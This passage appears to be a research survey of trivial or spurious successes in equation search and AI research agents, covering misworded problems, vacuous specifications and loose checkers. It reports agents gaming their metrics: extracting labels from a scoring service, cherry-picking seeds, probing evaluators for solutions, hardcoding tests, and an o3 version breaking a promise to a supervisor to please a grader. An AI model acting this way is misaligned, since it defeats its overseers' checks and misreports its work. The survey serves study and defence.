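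The best system with access to data got 31.5 percent of the rearranged equations right. Shojaee and colleagues give a best score of 28.1 percent for the invented terms, but their table shows that this is for materials science alone. Averaging the table's scores across all four fields, weighted by number of problems, gives about 13.5 percent for the best single system. All these scores come from small or older models, so they are weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026).

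The results also show that a system can fit the data well without finding the right equation. In materials science, one system using Llama-3.1-8B predicted every test value to within 10 percent on 88 percent of the problems, but found the correct form of the equation on only 4 percent. GPT-4o classified the form as correct or incorrect, ignoring the values of constants, and agreed with human judges on 94.6 percent of 130 sampled problems. That agreement is good overall, but GPT-4o and the human judges disagreed about as often as the weakest systems found the correct form.

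### Benchmarks with altered laws

Another way to prevent recitation is to make the textbook answer wrong. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changed known laws in 12 areas of physics to produce 324 problems. For example, gravity might weaken with the cube of the distance instead of the square, with the units of the gravitational constant adjusted to match. A model that recites Newton's law then gets no credit. This is a kind of contrast criterion for the discovery system, because an answer from memory fits the real world but not the altered one.

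The model also has to choose its own experiments. In some problems it can measure the altered law directly, while in others the law is one part of a larger system whose other equations are known. According to Paper Notes' summary of *NewtonBench*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best score, 75.9 percent, but its score fell to 40.3 percent on the complex systems. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) shows how researchers were running the benchmark in November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon judges whether each submitted law has the right form, again ignoring constants. A separate score measures prediction error on 5,000 inputs per problem, using the difference between log(prediction + 1) and log(true value + 1). This error is informative only where the true values aren't tiny. In a hypothetical problem with true values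 around 0.001, a law that always predicts zero would have an error of only about 0.001, though the check on the law's form would still reject it. The same flaw lets near-constants do well on a distance-from-zero score.

NewtonBench removes some of the difficulty of real discovery by telling the model which variables matter, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out. A model could also start from the textbook law and try small changes to it, which is much easier than finding an unfamiliar law. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier interactive benchmarks and uses simulated worlds with more unusual forces. The model places test particles, observes how they move under noisy conditions and revises its hypothesis. Part of its score depends on how well its law predicts the paths of new particles. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) also scores forecasts for experimental conditions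 the model has not seen.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses both published laws and altered versions of them, and grades each formula on fit and scientific validity. Models had trouble achieving both. They also did not consistently submit the best formula they had generated, so some failures occurred because a model found a good formula but submitted a worse one.

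Researchers can also measure recitation by varying what they tell the model. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that controls how much prior knowledge a model receives about a problem. If a model's score falls sharply when the description becomes less informative, its success with the fuller description probably depended on recognising the problem.

To test for false discoveries, a benchmark needs cases with nothing to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes one. Its first scene is a room with ordinary physics, three movable balls and a grey tile that doesn't affect motion. Each of the next 14 scenes changes one physical law. The designers wrote the rules of every scene, so they know the first has no altered law, which avoids the labelling problem in Ray's benchmark. But because only one scene is unaltered, the benchmark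 can measure missed laws much more precisely than false discoveries.

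## Trivial successes by AI research agents

The benchmarks described so far compare a program's formula with a known law. An open problem has no known answer, so an AI research agent's success depends on how people worded the problem, which program or person checks the result, and whether the agent can interfere with the check. All three went wrong in documented cases from 2025 and 2026.

### Correct answers to misread Erdős problems

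The mathematician Paul Erdős collected more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 that the site then marked as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes what mathematicians found when they graded the answers.

Aletheia checks its own proofs, and 212 answers passed this check. The graders set aside 12 of them as ambiguous and sorted the other 200:

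| Grade | Answers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Almost four in five of the correct answers did not address the intended question, so counting correct proofs would have overstated the number of useful ones nearly fivefold. The first figure in the table is the least certain because most first-round graders were not specialists in the relevant fields and worked quickly, and the specialists then examined only 27 answers closely.

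Most of the misreadings came from ambiguous terms. "Convolution", for example, can mean additive convolution or Dirichlet convolution. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but nobody had given Aletheia the explanation. In other cases, a condition was missing from the website or from Erdős's own papers, which made the problem too easy. Feng and colleagues planned to propose corrected wording for all 50.

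When a misreading made a problem trivial, the answer resembled an identity. Problem 75, which asks for an infinite graph with certain properties, was not trivial as stated on the website, and Aletheia solved that version correctly. Outside experts then pointed out that the graph should also have had a limited number of vertices. Erdős had included this condition in two papers but left it out of a third, which the website had copied accurately. None of the five kinds of trivial invariant covers this case. It is more like the pendulum program that received only positions and returned the equation of a circle, which is informative but isn't the energy law.

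Eight of the 13 useful answers were already in the literature. Aletheia had found the published solutions to five of these problems and apparently rediscovered the other three. These eight answers are analogous to repeated invariants, such as the square of an energy already found. Comparing gradients quickly exposes a repeated invariant, but Feng and colleagues spent more time searching the literature and checking each problem's intended meaning than on any other step. Their count of new solutions fell from nine to five during this work.

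### Formal statements with the wrong meaning

A proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every step of a proof by computer, would have rejected the flawed proofs. But it can't check whether the formal statement matches the mathematician's question.

DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that has to produce Lean proofs, ran into this problem with the word "density". The density of a set of whole numbers is the fraction of all whole numbers that belong to it. This fraction may never settle on a value as one counts higher, so mathematicians also define a lower and an upper density, roughly the lowest and highest values it keeps returning to. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that the agent solved two Erdős problems under the plain definition, which exposed the ambiguity. After Bloom's site changed the wording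 to "lower density" in problem 125 and "upper density" in part of problem 741, the agent solved both again.

The agent solved nine of 353 formal statements in total. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) later found that these nine belonged to seven problems, four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved. Two others remain open because the agent solved only some parts or a variant. The seventh is the first part of problem 741, where the answer is no for plain density, yes for upper density and still unknown for lower density.

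A similar mix-up occurred with a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample to the intended version, which the researchers wrote as a formal statement and the agent proved correct.

Such errors are common, but few of them make a statement trivial. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 formal statements, has corrected 291 that did not match their sources. An audit of 100 statements, half of them solved research problems and the rest mostly simpler tests, found 14 mismatches. Seven of these were still valid problems at least as hard as the original, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak. At most two allowed a trivial shortcut.

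Trivial solutions can make up most of an agent's successes even when only 2 percent of the statements have a shortcut. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 statements, of which 20 have a trivial shortcut, and solves all 20 along with 1 percent of the rest. It reports about 30 solutions, two thirds of which are trivial. Equation search has the same problem because it keeps the best-scoring candidates, however rare they are.

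*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, August 2026) tested language models on 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. In an online discussion of the results, *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, D. S. McNeil pointed out that one conjecture was only that every term of a sequence "is defined". Functions in the proof language Lean have a value for every input, so the formal version was probably an identity, true of any sequence. The model proved the statement and also noticed the mistake in its wording.

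Contradictory assumptions are harder to see. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a theorem with contradictory assumptions can be proved whatever its conclusion, just as the constant 7 is conserved in every system. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. Its translation back into ordinary language looked faithful, but a review of the proof found that two of the assumptions contradicted each other.

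The researchers then added an automatic check that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion. They made their checks strict because they would rather flag some correct statements than miss an incorrect one. Rejecting every formula that has a single value over the dataset carries the same risk, since it can discard a true invariant.

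*Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the idea behind this check to 2001 work by Beer and colleagues on vacuity, the computer science term for a specification holding for the wrong reason. For example, "every request gets an answer" is true of a system that never receives a request.

### Program specifications that ask for too little

Software verification has the same weakness, because a verifier proves only that a program meets its specification. In a case from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a language model had to write a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, together with a proof that it does so. The specification required the result to be in order and also required, for every number x:

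x is in the result if and only if (x is in the input, and x occurs exactly once in the result)

The model wrote a program that always returns an empty list. No x is in an empty list, so the left side is false. No x occurs exactly once in it either, so the right side is also false, and the two sides agree for every input.

For the input 5, 3, 5, this specification rejects some wrong results, such as (5, 3), (3, 3) and (4), but it accepts (3), (5) and the empty list as well as the correct answer (3, 5). This is because it never requires the program to keep any of the input numbers. The near-constant 1/(100 + x)² has a similar defect. Requiring every input number to appear in the result would fix the specification. The file also contained a worked example that would have ruled out the empty list, but it was in a comment, which Lean ignores.

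Other specifications are also too permissive. One task in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) concerned pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than 1. A language model's specification required only that the two numbers were not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6, which share the factor 3.

How often this happens depends on what counts as a meaningful specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) reports a test of a system that uses Claude Opus 4.7 to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the system's answers to a standard set of programming tasks, but only 1.9 percent of the answers came with a proof tied to a property that the specification defined. In one common form, the program's expected outputs appeared as assumptions that Dafny checks when the program runs. The verifier had then proved facts such as that the program stops, but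 not that it computes the right answer. The other 97 percent of accepted programs may still be correct, but they lack the proof that the word "verified" suggests.

Empty specifications seem to be much rarer than weak ones. *Re:Form* (2025) compared generated specifications with reference versions and classified 115 failures. Sixty specifications were too weak, 51 failed verification, and only four were trivial. A check only for empty specifications would therefore miss most of these failures.

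A better check is to see what else the specification would accept. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a program that swaps the case of letters and leaves other characters unchanged. One generated specification covered only lowercase input and allowed the result to be any capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would have satisfied it. The verifier accepted this specification and also an empty one that required nothing. The researchers calculated a completeness score using altered copies of the program, which the verifier should reject if the specification is good. The empty specification scored 0.09, the weak one 0.36 and an exact one 0.94.

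This is a contrast criterion that uses altered programs instead of shuffled data. It still gave the empty specification some credit, because the verifier had failed on one altered copy for an unrelated reason.

Ordinary tests also help expose weak specifications. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote specifications for 110 programs, and some passed the verifier but were too weak to pass the tests. For four programs whose specifications were faulty in other ways, the researchers added examples that a correct specification should reject, and the model then corrected all four.

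### Loose checkers in evolutionary search

In the cases so far, the checker worked correctly but the statement it checked was badly worded. A checker can also make mistakes when the problem is worded well.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for mathematical objects using an evolutionary loop much like that of symbolic regression, except that a language model alters programs and an evaluator scores the object each program finds. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 problems and observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited loopholes in the setup.

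Some loopholes came from checking a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. For example (this one is not from the paper), suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks only 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is zero at all 11 points, but it is negative everywhere else. It belongs with the formulas that are constant only on the sample, like xv on the four readings of the spring. Checking at intervals of 0.01 would catch this function but not −sin²(1000πx).

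The search also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the evaluation. None of the five kinds fits this well, because the formulas in those cases passed tests that gave consistent results. Georgiev and colleagues also found that the search sometimes moved toward stable, trivial solutions, and concluded that avoiding them takes a cleverly designed evaluator.

Exact evaluation avoids the first problem. In one task, AlphaEvolve had to find small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. The points lay on a finite grid that wraps around after a prime number of steps, p, so a program could check every point. AlphaEvolve's score depended on many large primes at once, which discouraged constructions that work for only one. In three dimensions, it found sets of at most

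p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. A second AI system derived a proof and a third turned it into a Lean proof. The improvement on earlier work was real but small, and affected only the lower-order terms.

Some benchmarks for open problems still depend on numerical matching. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that HorizonMath accepts a proposed exact formula if its value agrees with a very precise reference number. A program could pass by writing out that number, so the benchmark uses a language model to reject such answers. Ruijter's product of tangent lines has the same defect.

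Tsoukalas and colleagues found another flaw in their agent's intermediate scores. A language model rated unfinished proofs by how plausible, clear and novel they looked. In the highest-rated failures, the agent had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when told not to. Some other top-rated attempts relied on "established" theorems that did not exist. The ratings misdirected the search, but none of these attempts counted as a success, because the final check in Lean does not accept a proof with an unproved step.

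### Agents that run experiments

An agent that runs machine-learning experiments usually tries to improve a number, such as a program's speed or a model's accuracy. Reward hacking, a form of metric gaming, means raising this number without making the improvement it was meant to measure.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports measured rates of trivial successes. In the study, an agent repeatedly rewrote its own software, and the researchers selected among the rewrites by grade. They then tested some versions of the agent on a different kind of task, replacing parts of a program with faster code for graphics chips. The score depended on the code's speed and on whether its output matched the original program's.

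| Agent | Reward hacking rate |
| --- | --- |
| Starting version | 55% |
| Later version | 39% |
| Latest version tested | 32% |
| Agent designed by people | 39% |

The rate of reward hacking fell on tasks that had played no part in the selection, although selecting by a grade might be expected to raise it. The researchers can't tell which rewrites were responsible. A rate of 32 percent is still high enough that anyone using this agent's speed figures would need to check every result. Code that gives the right output only on the test inputs would have the same flaw as a formula that is constant only on the sample.

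Other reports from 2026 describe incidents without giving rates. *CheatBench* (2026), a study of reward gaming from the Center for AI Safety, summarises several. In one case, Anthropic rewarded agents for honesty during training, and they learned to add excessive disclaimers and address reviewers their instructions had never mentioned. Anthropic went back to an earlier point in the training. A disclaimer can make an answer compatible with almost any outcome, as a wide tolerance does for a near-constant, so the training probably rewarded statements that excluded very little.

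The UK AI Security Institute found agents probing the evaluation software to see whether it would reveal the solution. Investigators of public benchmarks also documented agents retrieving reference solutions. These cases have no counterpart among the five kinds of trivial invariant, because a formula in symbolic regression can score well on a bad fitness function but can't open the file that contains the answer. Better wording of the task would not have helped, because the agents were bypassing the task rather than misreading it.

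Adamczewski's setup for the number-sequence conjectures shows one way to block this access. The agent works in a container, an isolated part of the computer, without a network connection, and only the text of its proof leaves the container. A second container compiles the proof with a clean copy of Lean, so the verdict doesn't change if the agent alters its own copy. A third checks that the proof establishes the original statement from the permitted axioms.

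Isolation does not remove errors in the statements or in the checking program. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492 conjectures, according to the first checker. A second checker rejected its proofs for five conjectures whose formal versions had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that the first had run out of computing resources to check. The corrected total was 144, so these errors barely affected the result.

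### Results on exactly stated problems

The same methods also produced major results in 2026, and some of the best evidence comes from statements written before anyone had a solution. In July, Levent Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. *Formal Conjectures* already contained the statement, and a Lean proof confirmed the counterexample against it. OpenAI also used the collection's existing statement for its proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

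Writing the statement in advance prevents anyone from adjusting the question to fit the answer, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is the one experts most wanted. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), specialists care mostly about the two-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture, which is still open. The survey also reports that in August OpenAI released results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean proofs.

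The results on Erdős problems vary much more in importance. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved by itself with no earlier solution known. The proof is complete and has been checked in Lean, but the problem was minor and known methods were enough to solve it. Problem 1196 attracted more interest. Nature reports that Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, solved it with ChatGPT, using a strategy that surprised specialists. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an AI system that later produced full Lean proofs for this problem and for problem 1051, whose solution was one of the five new ones that survived the grading of Aletheia's answers.

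It can be unclear whether a success is trivial, as with the AI proof of Problem 124. *Formal Conjectures* lists the proof among the collection's early successes and notes that it did not need an extra assumption that the formal statement unintentionally included. Feng and colleagues cite the same problem as an example of flawed wording, because the solution followed trivially from published work.

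Adamczewski and Bloom tried to settle which problems were important before running any models. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person solved them, and he selected or reviewed a Lean statement of each. Five models then had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

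In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved three more problems. One, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture.

GPT-6 Astra made 172 complete attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none of them. This suggests that few of the formal statements contain an easy loophole, since the model would probably have found some if there were many.

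## Which lessons carry over to AI research agents

The argument for applying the lessons of equation search to AI research agents has three premises:

1. Programs returned trivial invariants because those formulas satisfied the objective, which asked for less than its authors meant.
2. Lists of forbidden answers did not stop this. Scoring a consequence that empty answers lack did better.
3. Research agents search under objectives with the same gap.

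If these hold, people who write objectives for research agents should score such consequences and spend less effort on naming bad answers.

The first premise is mostly true, but not every failure came from the objective. Some searches got stuck on curves that followed half a circle, runs that all started from x = 2 hid the variation in the energy, and the published score for more than two variables contained an algebraic mistake. Someone whose agent returns empty results should check the search, the data and the code before rewriting the objective.

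The second premise needs qualifying, because a list did work for ABACUS, whose formulas could disguise a tautology in far fewer ways than Schmidt and Lipson's. An agent that writes its own code could disguise one in more ways than either system.

A similar problem arises in training language models, where developers sometimes use a monitor to detect cheating and subtract reward for it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that this can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their method, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This could also prevent cheating that the monitor missed, although they tested it only on small models with simple monitors. GRAFT neither lists bad answers nor scores a consequence, so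 it is an option that the second premise doesn't cover.

### Agents under a measurable objective

One experiment directly supports the third premise. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it did as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning existing methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

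The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, they used the fact that the most frequent answer was often correct. They trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built on it. They extracted correct labels from the scoring service by changing one prediction at a time and checking which version scored higher. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

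On coding questions, the agents wrote tests and ran the code to see whether it worked, as a sensible programmer would. This counted as cheating only because the research question was about learning from a weak teacher, so it is more like the pendulum's circle than like x − x.

Unlike a formula, an AI research agent can use the scores it receives to work out hidden labels. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed such tricks only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and kept using the tricks.

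Similar behaviour appears outside research tasks. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained in four environments with loopholes often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems as routinely hardcoding test cases, training on test data and downplaying problems.

The third premise is therefore true, but it understates the problem. Scoring a better consequence can make an objective reward what its author meant it to, but it doesn't stop an agent from using the scoring system to get the answers.

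### When a proxy can be gamed

A more careful author might hope to write an objective with no gap at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, showed how rarely this is possible. They distinguish the true reward, which measures what people want, from the proxy that the system optimises. The two are hackable if they rank some pair of policies (ways of behaving) in opposite orders:

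proxy(A) > proxy(B) and true(A) < true(B)

If no such pair exists, improving the proxy can never make the true result worse.

In one of their examples, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values all three rooms equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Adding the bedroom to the proxy makes it unhackable, as long as the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it.

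The second proxy fails when policies can make random choices. Suppose policy A cleans the attic half of the time and policy B always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives 0.5 to A and 0 to B, while the owner's values are 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the system can choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. A constant proxy meets this definition of safety trivially, because it never prefers one policy to another.

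If the list of policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies exist. As we gradually change the true reward's values, no two policies swap ranks before they tie, and at the first tie the altered reward differs from the true one without reversing any of its rankings. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this theorem. If the vectors recording how often each policy takes each action in each state all lie on one line, every pair of policies ties at once, and the altered reward is constant across policies.

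The same paper extends the question to world models, the learned simulators that some systems use for planning. A world model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. For world models, even limiting the choice to a few policies does not guarantee a model that is both useful and unexploitable. An agent that tests its ideas in a simulator can therefore choose badly even if the simulator predicts well on average.

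*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls unhackability "clearly too restrictive". A proxy fails that test if it reverses the true reward's ranking of even one pair of policies, including a pair no search would come near. The paper instead starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour, and examines whether optimising the proxy destroys the correlation. This approach fits equation search well. Low variance is a fair sign of a law among the formulas a physicist would think to write, but a search soon reaches formulas no physicist would write, where the correlation can fail.

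Reward hacking is easier to rule out when an agent has fewer policies to choose from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable over a set of just two policies, the one that scores highest under the repaired proxy and a reference policy. A research agent that writes code chooses from an enormous set.

### An objective revised step by step

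An invented example shows how an author might revise an objective. A delivery company gives an agent a table of 10,000 deliveries, 2,000 of them late, and tells it to find a regularity that holds in at least 99 percent of the rows. The table below shows six answers. Its last column assumes that next month's 10,000 deliveries have the same proportions.

| Statement | True in real rows | True in shuffled rows | Wrong forecasts of lateness |
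| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every parcel is late or not late | 100% | 100% | 2,000 |
| Every parcel weighs under 1,000 kg | 100% | 100% | 2,000 |
| If a parcel weighs over 50 kg, it is late | 99.5% | 99.5% | 2,036 |
| Total = fee + tax | 100% | about 0% | 2,000 |
| If the customer got a refund, the parcel was late | 100% | 84.8% | 100 |
| If carrier B takes a parcel over 300 km, it is late | 99.5% | 88% | 600 |

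The agent could start with the first statement, which is a tautology. If the company bans tautologies, the second statement still passes, and if it also bans obvious limits, the third still passes. Only 60 parcels weigh more than 50 kg. The other 9,940 rows satisfy the third statement automatically, so it would pass even if it were false for every heavy parcel.

In its first real revision, the company shuffles the values in the last column that each statement mentions and requires the statement to hold much less often afterwards. This removes the first three answers without having to list them individually. The best answer is now that the total equals the fee plus the tax. This is true and rules out many possible values, but it holds because the company's own software calculates the total that way.

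Next, the company scores each statement by how well it helps forecast which parcels will be late next month. A forecast that no parcel will be late gets 2,000 wrong, and knowing how the total is calculated doesn't improve it. The refund statement cuts the errors to 100. But customers get refunds after their parcels arrive late, so the company can't use this forecast. It therefore restricts the agent to information available when a parcel leaves the warehouse, and the statement about carrier B then scores highest.

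The 99 percent threshold can also reject informative claims. The claim that parcels are late exactly when carrier B takes them more than 300 km is more informative than the version in the table, but it is wrong in 600 rows and so holds in only 94 percent of all rows. The original objective would have rejected it for falling below the threshold, which the forecasting score doesn't need.

Carrier B may be slow on long routes, or its scanners may record arrivals in the wrong time zone. The forecast would succeed in either case, because next month's data would come from the same scanners. To tell which explanation is right, someone has to inspect the scanners or test the claim where the carrier uses different ones.

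### Score a checkable consequence

The first design rule is to reward something an empty answer cannot supply, such as a better forecast of late parcels. The objective's author then doesn't have to anticipate every form an empty answer might take.

The drawback of a strict rule is that it can exclude results that would surprise people, because its author has to decide in advance what a discovery should be good for. An agent that found evidence of fraud in the delivery fees would get no credit under the final objective, because fraud doesn't help to forecast lateness. Similarly, *AI Poincaré 2.0* missed a real momentum because it restricted its inputs to exclude trivial quantities.

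This is a serious objection, but loosening the rule would bring the trivial answers back. A better compromise is to use the strict score to decide what the agent may report as a finding, and have the agent keep a separate list of the rejects that score highest on the looser test. A person can then check that list for anything unexpected.

### Compare with null or altered data

The second rule is to repeat the agent's full search on shuffled data, in which there is nothing to find, and to compare the best result with the best result of an equally long search on the real data. Checking only the final answer on shuffled data is not enough, because that ignores how many statements the agent tried. If 1 percent of meaningless statements pass a test by chance, an agent that tries 1,000 of them will find about ten that pass.

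Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found that such cases also matter in training. They trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours the researchers had planted in them. To keep false alarms low, they had to include models with nothing planted. In their best configuration, these models made up half of the training, and the trained model scored 99.6 (apparently out of 100) for avoiding false alarms while matching a larger model overall.

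The comparison depends on how realistic the altered data is. Shuffling can create impossible combinations, such as a bicycle courier with a 900 kg parcel, so the altered rows may need the kind of reweighting that Teichner and colleagues use. An agent may also notice that a dataset looks shuffled and report nothing for that reason, which would make its false discovery rate look lower than it is.

### Try known answers first

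Before starting the search, whoever writes the objective should use it to score a few answers already known to be good or bad, which takes little time. Scoring one arbitrary formula with Schmidt and Lipson's published scoring equation for several variables would have exposed the equation's flaw, and checking a double pendulum's energy against the labels in *From Data to Laws* would have exposed a mislabelled system. The test needs good answers as well as bad ones, because a metric that rejects everything would pass a test made only of bad answers.

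However, people can test only for failures they have thought of, and Wen and colleagues had predicted none of theirs. A partial remedy is to let an agent try to exploit the metric in a trial run, add any exploits it finds to the known-bad answers, and repeat. That process may never end, for the same reason that Schmidt and Lipson's simplifier never caught every identity. But it should at least catch the simple tricks, which a search tends to find first.

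### Test under new conditions

The fourth rule is to check the result on data from a different source. Wen and colleagues tested two methods that their agents had developed on a dataset of chat preferences on mathematics and coding. Both worked on mathematics, but one failed on coding. They also tried a method on a production model, where it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They attribute this to how they elicited answers from the model rather than to a basic limit, but the high score on the original task did not guarantee a useful method.

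In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) got better results with later agents. The agents looked for training methods to reduce ten faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy. The strongest methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

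A shortcut can still work under new conditions. In Wen and colleagues' mathematics and coding tasks, tricks that exploited patterns in the data also succeeded on the harder questions held out for testing. The carrier's faulty clock would likewise go undetected in a test on next month's deliveries. Testing under new conditions can also wrongly reject a real regularity, because some hold only within a limited range. A metal spring's force is proportional to its stretch only until the spring bends out of shape. When a result fails under new conditions, the agent should report where it stops holding, and the author should not automatically reject it.

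### Keep several candidates and let a person choose

Schmidt and Lipson's program returned about ten formulas for each system, and a person picked the law. Research agents could also return a short list of candidates for a person to choose from. Anthropic recommends a similar workflow in its account of the work on ten faults, in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with them.

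Having several candidates helps only if they differ. When Wen and colleagues let their agents choose their own directions, most converged on a few, such as training a model on its own answers. Giving each agent a different vague direction prevented this and led to higher scores. Detailed plans written in advance did much worse, partly because they too clustered around a few ideas.

This rule still relies on a grader, because a person can also be misled by a well-written report. For years, biologists accepted life-history ratios because they passed a test that random fractions also pass. It is also unclear whether experts reliably know which ideas will work. In the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, starting the agents from experienced researchers' ideas did not improve the results. Wen and colleagues expect agents that optimise only for outcomes to produce ideas that people find hard to verify.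 The rule is most useful when candidates are short enough for someone to read in full, as the ten formulas were.

### Models that respond to their grader

All five rules assume that the candidate does not react to how it is scored. The formula 1/(1000 + x²) stays the same when the researcher changes the fitness function, but a trained model may have learned what graders usually reward and may adjust its behaviour to match.

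*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026) describes a way to measure whether a model is reward-seeking, meaning that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one test, a version of OpenAI's o3 had to produce a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model returned 4.

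Telling a model what the grader wants is a poor way to measure the tendency, because the model may suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues instead trained it on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers that described the grader's preferences as fact. They made two copies of each model. In one, the documents said that the grader preferred a certain style of code and that users preferred the opposite. In the other, they swapped the preferences. The measure is

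gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy uses it)

and a large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader over the users.

The measure needs a second party with opposing preferences. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes earlier experiments in which the documents gave only one party's preference. Models trained to please different parties then shifted by roughly the same amount, because each inferred that the party it was trained to please would want the same thing. When the documents described two parties in conflict, the measure mostly identified which one a model had learned to please. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. Højmark and colleagues give plausible reasons for attributing this to the model's training,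 but a check against known answers is weaker when a wrong result is explained away.

They then applied the method to saved versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that the task required. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
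| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late version already broke the promise close to 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents, so most of its gap comes from the documents that made it more honest. It mostly kept the promise when it believed the grader wanted it to.

On other tasks, the trend was clear for short programming exercises but mixed for realistic coding work. It also comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on one model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that all training of this kind produces reward-seeking.

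If an agent does seek reward, the design rules become less reliable. Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeking model and one that pursues its developers' goals behave identically when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Improving the metric makes the two models agree more often, which makes them harder to tell apart. In equation search, a researcher can at least read two formulas that have the same score. The closest equivalent for a model is to change its beliefs about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes, which requires access to its training.

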